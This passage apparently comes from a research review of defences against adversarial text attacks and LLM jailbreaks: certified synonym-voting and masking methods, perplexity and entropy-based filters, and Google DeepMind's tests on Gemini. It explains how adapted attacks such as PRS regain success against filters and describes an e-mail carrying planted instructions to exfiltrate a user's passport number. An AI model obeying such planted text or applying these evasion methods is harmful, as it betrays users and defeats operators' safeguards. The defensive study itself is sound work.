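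The argument is plausible, but averaging five samples is a weak test because it still leaves about 45% of the noise. RS&V already combines 25 copies for each reply. If the attackers in the querying test received those combined scores, they were in effect already averaging, which makes the result somewhat more reassuring. But none of the five attacks had been redesigned to find texts that stay misclassified under random substitution.

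A later defence shows that redesigning an attack can make a large difference. *RMLM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to confuse attackers by altering a quarter of the words at random, about half of them by substituting synonyms. A version of BERT then corrects the text before classification. Against attackers with no limit on queries or altered words, the random step alone raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB by an average of 16.5 points, but only to between 6% and 30%, with attack success rates of 67% to 93%. The full framework reached an accuracy of 33% to 55%.

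Wang, Liu and colleagues then designed an attack on their own corrector. For BERT on AG's News, accuracy fell from 76.3% under ordinary PWWS to 46.4%, and the attack's success rate rose from 17.5% to 50.3%. For a small convolutional network on IMDB, accuracy fell from 32.5% to 7.5%. These attacks altered most of the words, so a human reader would probably notice them. RS&V has no corrector, so this attack would not carry over to it directly. But RS&V has been tested only against standard attacks, and the corrector framework performed much worse against an attack designed for it than against the standard one.

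Newer attacks also depend less on the defended model's outputs. The attack in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) uses a list of damaging word swaps, scored in advance, and tries the most promising first. On IMDB reviews, it fooled an undefended BERT 99.7% of the time using 27 queries on average, compared with 107 for TextFooler and 1,439 for PWWS. With a list prepared on a different but similar model, it needed about 30 queries and succeeded 99.3% of the time.

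Enhos and colleagues did not test RS&V, so what follows is inference. Random replies can't affect choices an attacker has already made. Those choices alone would probably not be enough, because RS&V already undoes most swaps chosen without regard to it. But an attacker could run RS&V on their own model and keep only the swaps that tend to survive the vote. Averaging over repeated queries would also be practical, because repeating each of the 27 queries 25 times would take about 690 queries, less than half of what PWWS uses without averaging.

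## SAFER: a synonym vote with a mathematical guarantee

Tests with existing attacks can't show that RS&V would withstand a better one. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses a similar vote over random synonym versions of a text. For many texts, it can prove that no combination of word swaps will change the label, provided the attacker replaces each word only with a synonym from a set fixed in advance.

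### The certificate

SAFER replaces every word of the incoming text with a random member of that word's replacement set, which can be the word itself. The classifier labels the result. SAFER repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. If $X$ is the text, $Z$ a random version of it and $f$ the classifier, then the vote share of label $c$ over an unlimited number of versions is

$$g(X,c)=\Pr\big(f(Z)=c\big)$$

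Each word $x$ has a synonym set $S_x$, from which the attacker may pick a substitute, and a replacement set $P_x$, from which SAFER draws. The certificate depends on how many replacements a word shares with its possible substitutes:

$$q_x=\min_{x'\in S_x}\frac{|P_x\cap P_{x'}|}{|P_x|}$$

This is the overlap for the substitute $x'$ that shares the fewest. If "sad" and "bleak" have 100 replacements each and 95 of them are the same, their overlap is 0.95. For a whole text in which the attacker may change every word, Ye and colleagues define

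$$q_X=1-\prod_{x\in X}q_x$$

and prove that, for every permitted altered text $X'$ and every label $c$,

$$|g(X',c)-g(X,c)|\le q_X$$

At worst, the correct label $y$ loses $q_X$ and its closest rival $y_B$ gains $q_X$. The label therefore can't change if

$$g(X,y)-g(X,y_B)-2q_X>0$$

The bound holds because the synonym sets overlap. If an attacker replaces "sad" with "bleak", SAFER draws from a different set of 100 words, but 95 of them are the same as before. One can therefore pair the random versions of the two texts so that both versions are identical in 95% of the pairs. The classifier gives identical texts the same label, so the votes can differ only in the other 5%. After several swaps, the two versions in a pair are identical only if the draws match at every changed position, and the probability of that is the product of the overlaps. The argument works for any classifier. Ye and colleagues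 also prove that nobody can tighten the bound without knowing more about the classifier than its vote shares.

For example, suppose the attacker can replace three words in a film review, with overlaps of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. Their product is 0.838, so $q_X$ is 0.162. If the classifier labels 90% of the random versions "positive", no permitted attack can push that share below 73.8%. The formula gives 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.324 = 0.476, which is above zero, so SAFER certifies the review. If the classifier labels only 60% "positive", the result is −0.124 and SAFER can't certify the review, even though there may be no successful attack.

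Long texts need overlaps very close to 1. With 20 replaceable words at an overlap of 0.95 each, $q_X$ is 0.64, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. At 0.99 each, $q_X$ is 0.18. Ye and colleagues get such high overlaps by linking each word to its synonyms, to their synonyms, and so on, then using the 100 linked words closest to the original as its replacement set. If a linked group has fewer than 100 members, every word in it gets the same replacement set, so their overlap is exactly 1 and swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote. This is much like the Synonym Encoding Method, which gives a whole cluster one code.

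Choosing the size of the replacement sets involves a trade-off, which Ye and colleagues measured with a small convolutional network on IMDB. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that SAFER both labels correctly and certifies.

| Largest replacement set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 words | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
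| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Larger sets overlap more, so nearly every correctly labelled text also gets a certificate. But they contain more words that differ in meaning from the original, so the reviews the classifier has to label become more garbled.

### Why the proof needs thousands of samples

Nobody can run an unlimited number of random versions, so SAFER has to estimate the vote shares from a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. With $n$ versions, the true share is, with probability $1-\delta$, no more than

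$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

below the measured one. At 99% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.01, and the error is about 0.30 for 25 versions and 0.02 for 5,000. Halving the error takes four times as many versions.

Ye and colleagues used 5,000 versions and 99% confidence. Their test subtracts more than a single $\varepsilon$ because it compares two labels and must allow for errors in the estimated vote shares of all labels. With two labels, it subtracts 0.046 from the left side of the condition at 5,000 versions and would subtract 0.65 at 25. The review with a 90% vote still passes at 5,000 versions, with 0.43 to spare. At 25 versions, a review with the same three overlaps would pass only if all 25 votes agreed. RS&V's 25 copies are therefore far too few for a useful certificate, although they are enough for a useful vote.

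On IMDB, SAFER certified 87.35% of reviews with BERT and 81.16% with the small network. With SAFER, a permitted attack can succeed on at most 8% of the reviews that the small network labels correctly, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. By comparison, TextFooler, which could query the model, cut undefended BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%, a success rate of about 78%.

On Amazon product reviews with five labels, the small network's certified accuracy was only 24.92%. If the labels are star ratings, neighbouring ones are easy to confuse, which would make the vote close. The best earlier method reached 14.00% on Amazon and 79.74% on IMDB. It computes the range of possible outputs layer by layer, so it needs access to the network's structure, and Ye and colleagues could not apply it to BERT.

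These figures come from classifiers that Ye and colleagues had trained on randomly substituted texts. The guarantee also applies to the exact vote shares, which a service would have to estimate from a sample of versions. If an attack on a certified text cut the correct label's share to 55%, that label would still win the exact vote, but a vote of 25 sampled versions would be wrong about 30% of the time.

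### A guarantee without a synonym list

SAFER's certificate covers only swaps within the defender's synonym sets, which Ye and colleagues built from counter-fitted vectors with a strict similarity threshold. An attacker can use another list, let a language model propose words, or misspell a word. If even one substitute shares no replacements with the original word, its overlap is 0, so the whole product is 0 and the bound no longer guarantees the result of the vote. Ye and colleagues left attacks with words outside the list to future work.

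RanMASK, which Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduce in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, needs no synonym list. It hides a random share of the words in each copy of a text, and a classifier trained on texts masked this way votes on the copies. A copy that hides every word the attacker changed is identical to a copy of the original text. RanMASK can therefore certify a text against changes to any *d* words, whatever the attacker puts there, including misspellings. But *d* has to be small, while SAFER's guarantee allows for changes to every word.

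For a text of $h$ words of which $k$ stay visible, the chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

$$\Delta=1-\binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

When 90% of the words in a 44-word news item are hidden, each copy shows four words. If the attacker changes five words, Δ is 0.39, meaning that 39% of the copies show at least one changed word. In the worst case, all of those copies switch to the wrong label, so the correct label needs 89% of the original vote to keep its majority.

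Zeng and colleagues lower this requirement by multiplying Δ by β, the share of correct votes among copies that show a changed word, because only votes that were correct before the attack can be lost. They estimate β by the correct label's share of the whole vote, which cuts the requirement in the example to 83%. They checked this estimate with randomly chosen positions, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. If a review's verdict depends on the word "love", copies that show "love" vote correctly more often than average, and an attacker would target those votes. The estimate is then too low, so the method certifies more changes than it should. Setting β to 1 would be safe but would certify fewer changes.

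With the estimate, RanMASK certified more than half of the AG's News items against any five changed words, and more than half of single film-review sentences against any two. It used 5,000 copies per text for the certificate and 1,000 for a prediction, at 95% confidence. The five-word result on news required hiding 90% of each text, and clean accuracy was then 91.1%, compared with 96.2% when 40% was hidden. On film reviews, the classifier could only guess when 90% was hidden, because most copies no longer contained a word that expressed an opinion.

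### A benchmark that denies defenders the attacker's synonyms

Li and colleagues argued that a defender can't expect to know which synonyms an attacker will use. In their benchmark, the attackers took synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, or from BERT in the case of BERT-Attack, and the defenders took theirs from ordinary word vectors. All the attackers could query the defended classifier and see its scores, but they had to keep to four limits:

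- They could consider at most 50 substitutes per word.
- They could change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in an IMDB review, which is about 13 and 21 words in texts of average length.
- A sentence-comparison model had to rate the altered text at least 0.84 out of 1 for similarity to the original.
- They could send at most 50 queries per word of the text, or about 2,200 for an average news item.

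The table gives attack success rates. FreeLB++ is a training method that shifts the word vectors in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. It needs only one forward pass at prediction time.

| Texts and defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, BERT alone | 94.5% | 79.6% | 75.0% | 71.0% |
| AG's News, SAFER | 94.3% | 66.1% | 56.1% | 58.2% |
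| AG's News, RanMASK | 91.7% | 58.7% | 50.9% | 46.1% |
| AG's News, FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 46.0% | 41.4% | 56.2% |
| IMDB, BERT alone | 92.1% | 88.8% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| IMDB, SAFER | 91.5% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| IMDB, RanMASK | 92.3% | 74.6% | 79.2% | 58.4% |
| IMDB, FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 51.0% | 53.6% | 56.9% |

SAFER's accuracy under attack on IMDB was 39% to 40%, compared with the 87% that Ye and colleagues had certified. FreeLB++ was more accurate than SAFER under every attack, needed only a single pass, and lost no clean accuracy.

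Missing synonyms explain only part of SAFER's decline. When Li and colleagues gave SAFER the attacker's synonym set on news items, TextFooler's success rate fell from 66.1% to 50.3%. The benchmark also used only 100 copies per news item and 16 per IMDB review, far too few for a practical certificate. It averaged the classifier's raw scores over the copies, but Ye and colleagues' theorem covers votes, where every copy counts equally. Raw scores have no upper limit, so a few altered copies with extreme scores can outweigh the rest.

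### Voting or averaging

Li and colleagues then compared averaging with a plain majority vote, again on news items under TextFooler. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 79.6% of the time.

| Defence | Attack success, averaged scores | Attack success, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 66.1% | 17.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 77.3% | 26.9% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 58.7% | 48.2% |

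Hiding 5% of the words in a news item removes about two words. This hardly hindered the attack when the copies' scores were averaged, but it appeared to stop most attacks when the label was chosen by majority vote. Hiding two words can't have repaired that many texts. Li and colleagues explain that nearly all the copies vote alike when they differ so little. If the vote stays at 100%, the correct label's score doesn't fall, so TextFooler moves on from the word even if the substitute has brought the classifier close to an error.

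They therefore recommend averaging scores when testing defences. RS&V already adds up scores, so its results don't have this advantage. Neither figure is quite right for SAFER, because the theorem doesn't cover the averaged version, and the attack on the voting version gets too little feedback to guide its search. A label-only attack such as HLA would have tested the vote more fairly, but Li and colleagues didn't include one.

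Zeng and colleagues found a similar gap with RoBERTa on news items. TextFooler, which could query the classifier, succeeded 83.2% of the time without a defence, 52.1% against RanMASK with averaged scores and 39.6% against a majority vote. Zeng and colleagues also tried combining the vote with the idea behind perplexity filters, by hiding words more often if a language model gave them a low probability. On film-review sentences, this lowered TextFooler's success rate from 86.1% to 74.2% and clean accuracy by about two points. The certificate assumes that the choice of hidden words doesn't depend on the text, so it doesn't apply to this version.

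### When the substitutes are not synonyms

Many of the swaps that defeat SAFER should perhaps not count as synonym attacks. Chiang and Lee found that 75.4% of the WordNet swaps they examined used a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. Language models were a worse source of candidates. When BERT filled in a hidden word, its top 30 guesses included, on average, fewer than 0.5 WordNet synonyms for any sense of that word.

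Attack tools usually filter their candidates, but the filters miss most of the bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested the sentence-comparison model that Li and colleagues used for their similarity limit of 0.84. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity rating about as little as replacing them with synonyms. Even replacing them with random common words left the rating at roughly 0.80 or more. Some of the successful attacks in the benchmark therefore probably changed the text's meaning.

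This makes SAFER's narrow guarantee look more reasonable. A certificate that covered only true synonyms would cover the swaps that shouldn't change the label, and an attacker who needs other words often changes the text's meaning. But Ye and colleagues took SAFER's synonym sets from counter-fitted vectors, where many close neighbours are not synonyms, so the sets include other words too. SAFER's similarity threshold should remove the worst candidates, but Chiang and Lee found that word similarity is a poor way to separate synonyms that match the word's sense in context from those that don't.

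The certificate can therefore guarantee the same label for two texts that deserve different ones. A certified accuracy of 87% means that the label stays the same under every listed swap, but the label may no longer be correct, because nobody checked the meaning of the altered texts. The synonym sets also leave out many good paraphrases that a human attacker would think of.

### Certificates since 2025

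Recent work has tried to avoid the sampling or to extend certificates to chatbots. During training, *S-GBT* limits how fast a classifier's output changes as a word's vector moves, and how fast that rate itself changes. Together these limits bound the effect of any swap, so a prediction needs one forward pass and no random copies.

The method has formulas for only two older kinds of network. One, a recurrent network, reached 88.4% clean accuracy on IMDB, compared with 89.1% after ordinary training. Three query-based attacks succeeded on 8% to 14% of the reviews it had classified correctly, down from at least 98%. On Yahoo! Answers, clean accuracy fell by eight to nine points. *S-GBT* calls such results certified accuracy, but they only count failed attacks and don't show how many texts the bound protects from every attack.

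In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) certify ChatGPT-3.5 through its ordinary interface. They have a language model reduce each text to its most important words. They then make 1,000 versions with random synonyms, discard those whose meaning drifts from the main group, and take a vote. The average certificate covered 1.58 changed words for film-review sentences, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for school mathematics problems.

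There are reasons to doubt even these small numbers. Like Zeng and colleagues, they estimate a key term by the overall vote share. The certificate also applies to the shortened text, but the attacker changes the full text, and a single swap there could alter which words the language model keeps. More seriously, the proof treats the randomised versions of two texts as identical whenever the random step has replaced every word that differs between them. This is true if the step leaves blanks, but not necessarily if it inserts synonyms, because "bleak" and "sad" can have different synonyms. The proof has no counterpart to SAFER's overlap term, which accounts for this difference.

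*RobustMask* (2025) extends the masking argument to models that rank texts, and *SMSR* (2026) extends it to the stored memories of AI agents, where the attacker controls a limited number of entries.

Certificates are still much too small to cover a standard adversarial suffix, which has about 20 tokens. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used random token replacement to certify detectors of harmful requests. The guarantee covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens with GPT-4o as the detector, and 6.41 with a smaller open model when changes were confined to a suffix. When they attacked randomised defences using suffixes of standard length and full access to the models, the attacks failed more than 60% of the time. They attribute this largely to randomness obstructing the search, and expect that many working suffixes exist that the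 attacks didn't find.

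## An attack benchmark that requires fluent text

Jain and colleagues' filters worked in 2023 largely because GCG was a weak attack tool. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter against newer attacks. Their threat model, or set of rules about what an attacker may do, counts an attack only if its text would pass a simple perplexity filter. They adapted five attacks to this rule to compare them on equal terms.

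The attacker sends the chatbot one message, knows the filter completely and may have full access to the chatbot's parameters. The operator's system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, tells the chatbot to answer safely.

### Counting word pairs

The filter uses a table of counts instead of a neural network. Boreiko and colleagues took a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, program code and similar text, and counted how often each token directly follows each other token. The probability of a token $w_n$ after the token $w_{n-1}$ is then

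$$P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})=\frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

where $C$ is the number of occurrences. If "of" occurs a billion times and "of the" 200 million times, the probability of "the" after "of" is 0.2. Boreiko and colleagues add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the corpus gets a tiny probability instead of zero. An N-gram is a run of N tokens, and this model uses runs of two. Longer runs worked less well because too many of those in ordinary text are missing even from a corpus of this size.

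The filter scores every window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

The filter needs only table look-ups and no graphics processor. It moves a window across the prompt one token at a time and rejects the prompt if any window scores above 38,276.

That threshold comes from ordinary text. Boreiko and colleagues scored ten million windows left out of the counts, and 99.9% fell below it. The filter also kept 99.9% of the prompts in a separate collection of everyday instructions, and it rejected all 95 static GCG suffixes. It may reject long documents more often than short instructions. A 1,000-token text has 993 windows, so if one window in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the text contains about one such window on average. Overlapping windows tend to exceed it together, so many long texts would still have none.

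The limit is lenient towards isolated improbable pairs. If six of the seven pairs each have a probability of 1 in 100 and the seventh has a probability of 1 in a billion, the window scores only 1,000.

The filter rejects text in some languages much more often than text in English. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests and ran the filter on them without any attack. It rejected 0.3% of the English originals, but 26% of the Spanish versions, 29% of the German, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish. Few services could reject a quarter of all Spanish prompts, although Boreiko and colleagues describe the filter as generalising well on average. The rates for Chinese, Japanese and Korean were close to zero, perhaps because the tokeniser breaks those scripts into very small pieces that form common pairs.

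### Success rates under the limit

The benchmark uses 300 harmful requests and ten open-weight chat models. Two of the attacks, GCG and PRS, search for effective strings, whether or not they are readable. The other three, AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST, are designed to produce more natural text. The table gives average success rates over the ten models.

| Attack | No filter | Static attack, with filter | Adapted attack, with filter |
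|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(For static GCG with the filter, the paper prints an average of 9%, but its ten separate figures average 1%.)

A test with static attacks alone would make the filter look excellent, because it stops nearly all of the GCG and PRS attacks. After adaptation, PRS recovered almost all of its success, and GCG still did better on average than the three attacks designed to produce natural text. The averages hide large differences between the target models:

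| Target model | PRS, no filter | PRS, adapted | GCG, no filter | GCG, adapted | Best of the other three, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82% | 63% | 36% | 24% | 5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96% | 91% | 28% | 19% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 80% | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 96% | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 95% | 81% | 1% | 0% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94% | 91% | 24% | 22% | 15% |
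| Gemma 7B | 46% | 45% | 14% | 14% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94% | 91% | 32% | 30% | 50% |
| Starling 7B | 96% | 96% | 61% | 56% | 64% |
| Vicuna 13B | 98% | 95% | 70% | 60% | 55% |

Under the limit, PRS was the strongest attack by a wide margin on nine of the models, and on Gemma 7B it still succeeded three times as often as any other attack. GCG's lead over the attacks that write natural text is less clear, since it beat the best of them on only six of the ten models. PRS also places the request in a ready-made template, so its suffixes may not account for all of its success.

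The filter reduced PRS's success rate by 19 points on Llama 2 7B, the largest drop, but by only one point on Llama 3.1 8B. Boreiko and colleagues looked up the word pairs in the successful attacks and found a likely reason. Against Llama 2 7B, the unrestricted attack relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the corpus, which are very hard to use under the limit. The unrestricted attack on Llama 3.1 8B already used mostly common pairs.

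A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. It agreed with human labels on 92% of 2,000 replies, but it counted 4% of the failures as successes and missed 18% of the successes. False successes could therefore account for most of a rate of a few per cent, such as those of the weaker attacks on the Llama models, but not for the high rates of PRS.

### Does the limit make attacks fluent?

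The adapted text is more natural than the original, but it is not fluent. Boreiko and colleagues scored the PRS suffixes for Llama 2 7B with both the pair table and Llama 2 itself. The median score from the pair table fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit. The median perplexity according to Llama 2 fell from 784,487 to 56,338, but 99.9% of ordinary text scores below 5,000 on a similar measure. The pair table doesn't measure whether a sentence makes sense, so a jumble of words can pass if each word commonly follows the one before it.

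A filter that runs Llama 2 would therefore reject most of these suffixes. In a separate, smaller test with 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, Boreiko and colleagues adapted PRS to that kind of filter, using windows similar to the ten-token ones of Jain and colleagues. All the filters let through 99.9% of ordinary text.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Attacker's median computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations |
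| Word pairs | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ operations |
| Llama 2's own perplexity, in windows | 62% | 23.4 × 10¹⁶ operations |

The attack adapted to the windowed filter also passed a filter that scores the whole prompt. The language-model filter stopped no more attacks than the word-pair table, but attacks needed nearly seven times as much computation against it as without a filter, compared with one and a half times for the table. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for one data-centre chip, the median attack takes a minute and a half without a filter and still only about ten minutes against the language-model filter. These figures exclude the work somebody else had done to prepare PRS's template and starting suffix.

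### A cheap filter that adapted attacks can pass

Boreiko and colleagues still recommend the word-pair filter. It takes almost no computation to run, stops attackers who don't know about it and lowers the success rate of those who do. It also suits a benchmark, because testers have enough computing time to run adapted attacks against it. If a filter adds a lot of computation to each attempt, an attack may fail only because the tester ran out of computing time, and the chatbot will look safer than it is. They criticise language-model filters for this and write that the low success rates reported in 2023 created "a false sense of security".

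Jain and colleagues had argued that the computation an attack requires is an obstacle for attackers and that a defence which increases it is valuable. That is reasonable for a company deciding what to deploy, but the obstacle here is only about ten minutes of computation on one chip.

The comparison with 2023 is not quite fair, because Jain and colleagues used a much stricter threshold, at which their windowed filter let through only 91% of harmless prompts. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the word-pair filter until it kept 95% of ordinary text, adapted PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B, again with 50 requests. A perplexity filter may therefore limit even a strong adaptive attack if the operator is willing to reject one harmless prompt in twenty, but the hopeful conclusion of 2023 no longer holds at a false-positive rate that a service could tolerate.

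A stricter filter may also give less protection to other models. Boreiko and colleagues sent the suffixes they made for Llama 2 7B to larger models, including GPT-4o. For most of these models, success rates stayed high even for suffixes made under the stricter limits.

### Detecting a lasting shift

Some attacks don't need to adapt to a perplexity limit. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran BEAST against a spam classifier and a classifier for harmful replies. The attacker could query the classifier but did not account for a filter. The suffix raised the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in only two of 21 attacked texts, because the original text usually contained a passage with higher perplexity than any in the suffix. Howe and colleagues give no success rate for these texts. They concluded that perplexity filtering may help alongside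 other defences but is not practical on its own.

A detector could instead look for the point where the text changes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues presented one at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, called CPD Online (for change-point detection). It measures entropy, the chatbot's uncertainty about the next token:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<t})\ln p(v\mid x_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is the expected surprise of the next token under the model's predicted probabilities. It is low after "Happy birthday to" and high after "She bought a". Perplexity instead depends on the token that actually follows.

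The detector compares each token's entropy with a baseline from the system prompt, which is the same for every user. It subtracts the median entropy of the system prompt and divides by a measure of its spread. The result, $Z_t$, is therefore near zero for a typical token. The detector then keeps a running total that can't fall below zero,

$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t)$$

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. This is a standard test from 1954 for finding a lasting change in a series of measurements. One very uncertain token raises the total briefly, and a few tokens below the baseline bring it back to zero. A suffix that keeps entropy slightly high for a long stretch raises it steadily. Alshaalan and Rodrigues' poster shows an example with a threshold of 43.9. A shift of one unit per token would reach that in 44 tokens, while a 20-token suffix would need a shift of about 2.2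 units. Gibberish GCG suffixes produce such an abrupt rise, whereas the total climbs slowly for fluent ones. The last time the total was at zero also gives an estimate of where the suffix begins.

The running total is less reliable on long prompts because random ups and downs accumulate even if entropy never shifts. If the $Z_t$ were independent, with mean zero and standard deviation one, the total would reach 43.9 at some point in about 30% of harmless 1,000-token prompts, but almost never in 100-token prompts. Subtracting a small amount at every step would prevent this. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried subtracting 0.5, but the detector then did worse on all six chat models they tested.

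### Detection and false alarms

The main test used the matched prompts on which whole-prompt perplexity had done no better than chance. A random attack outscored a random harmless prompt in 82% to 91% of pairs, depending on the chat model, compared with 77% to 91% for the best windowed filter. The F1 score, which weighs precision and recall equally, was 77% to 85%, against 74% to 83% for the windows. (Flagging every prompt would score 67%, since half of them are attacks.)

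Alshaalan and Rodrigues give detection and false-positive rates only for a separate set of 724 attacks on Llama 2 7B, where they also varied the perplexity of the harmless prompts. They tested only static attackers, who do not adapt to the defence, and did not report how often the attacks succeeded against the chatbot.

| Perplexity of harmless prompts | Detected, CPD | False positives, CPD | Detected, 15-token windows | False positives, 15-token windows |
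|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the fluent attacks | 84% | 29% | 82% | 37% |
| Twice as high | 83% | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Three times as high | 84% | 18% | 100% | 99% |

The detector's bypass rate is thus about 16%. It handles improbable but harmless prompts better than the windowed filter does, but would still wrongly reject between a fifth and a third of them. These prompts are harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so the detector might wrongly reject a smaller share of harmless prompts in a real service.

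Most of the improvement seems to come from the running total rather than entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues computed the total from each token's negative log probability, which is used to calculate perplexity, the F1 score on Llama 2 7B rose from 82% to 87%. They kept entropy because it lets them take the baseline from the system prompt.

They suggest using the detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, the safety classifier. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to Llama Guard's first version. The two together caught 82% of the attacks, compared with 85% for Llama Guard alone. Their combined false-positive rate, calculated from the reported precision, was about 0.8%, far below that of the detector alone.

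However, all the attacks in that stream had suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that harmful requests without a suffix have about the same entropy as harmless ones. The arrangement would therefore let many plainly worded harmful requests and human-written jailbreaks skip Llama Guard, which might have recognised them.

### Attacks the detector was not tuned on

The detector's advantage over windows disappeared when Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without attacks from one tool and then tested on that tool's attacks. The detector's average F1 scores were 45% to 49%, compared with 47% to 51% for the windows. The scores are low partly because each test had far more harmless prompts than attacks. The comparison favours the windows because it uses the best window length for each test.

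The detector also responds only to rising entropy, and some attacks may not raise it. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) used models' intermediate layers to track entropy through harmful requests. It tended to fall in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and to rise in Gemma. This evidence is indirect, because the requests had no adversarial suffixes and the detector reads the final layer. But a suffix that lowered entropy would leave the running total at zero.

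Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. Some of their GCG suffixes were also optimised to get past Llama Guard, but none were optimised to keep entropy steady, which they acknowledge attackers may try. The 84% detection rate should therefore be compared with Boreiko and colleagues' result for attacks not adapted to the filter. Their word-pair filter stopped every PRS attack in that test, but the success rate returned to 82% once the attack was adapted.

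## Perplexity filters on retrieved documents and e-mails

In the chatbot tests described so far, the attacker typed the prompt. But many chatbots now read e-mails, web pages, calendar invitations and shared documents that neither the user nor the operator wrote, and an attacker can plant text in any of these. If a user asks for a summary of new e-mails and one of them contains an instruction to forward the others to a stranger, the model may forward them. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests gives little protection, because forwarding an e-mail is normally a legitimate request.

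A perplexity filter on retrieved documents and e-mails scores only that outside text. A user's own "ok" or "continue" therefore can't trigger it, and a long conversation can't dilute the planted text's effect on the score. A false alarm can also do less harm than one on a user's prompt, since the system could leave out one document and still answer. However, the filter has to handle every kind of text found in inboxes and search results, and the attacker may have written the whole document, including any ordinary prose around the attack.

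### Google DeepMind's test on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind ran a perplexity filter on early versions of Gemini 1.5. In each test conversation, the user had mentioned a passport number and then asked for a summary of the latest e-mail. The attacker had written that e-mail to make the model send them the number. The attacker knew neither the number nor the conversation, so the same e-mail had to work in many conversations.

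The filter computed the probability of the retrieved e-mail alone. Google DeepMind set the threshold by choosing a false-positive rate on 1,000 spam messages without planted instructions, which served as the harmless e-mails. The attacks were static, meaning they had been optimised against Gemini without the filter. Beam Search adds a string of unreadable tokens to a plain instruction. Actor Critic and TAP use a language model to write and revise readable text. TAP uses only Gemini's replies, while Beam Search and Actor Critic also use Gemini's probabilities.

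| Attack | Success without a filter, Flash | Success without a filter, Pro | Detected, Flash | Detected, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (unreadable) | 84.4% | 99.4% | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 97.6% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP (readable) | 82.4% | 87.8% | 0% | 0% |

These detection rates are for a false-positive rate of at most 1%. They correspond to bypass rates of 25% to 31% for the unreadable attack and 100% for both readable ones. Scoring the e-mail in windows improved detection of Beam Search. With 20-token windows, the best length tried, the filter detected 81% of the attacks with no false positives and 90.5% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The samples were probably small, since detection rates of 68.75% and 75% equal 11 and 12 out of 16.

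Google DeepMind warns that one threshold and one window length may not suit every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. This matters more for e-mail than for typed questions, because delivery notices and newsletters are full of long links and a programmer's inbox may contain error logs. Filtering by window makes the problem worse, since a single tracking link can fill a window. Spam is also not typical of harmless mail, so the false-positive rate in a real inbox could be quite different. Even at a rate of 1%, someone who has 50 e-mails a day summarised would get a false alarm every other day on average.

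### The same filter on Gemini 2.0

The filter gave much less protection on Gemini 2.0. This time the planted text was in a calendar invitation, and the threshold was again set for a 1% false-positive rate. Google DeepMind also ran adaptive attacks, which searched for text that worked despite the filter.

| Attack | Success, no filter | Success, static attack with filter | Success, adaptive attack with filter |
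|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

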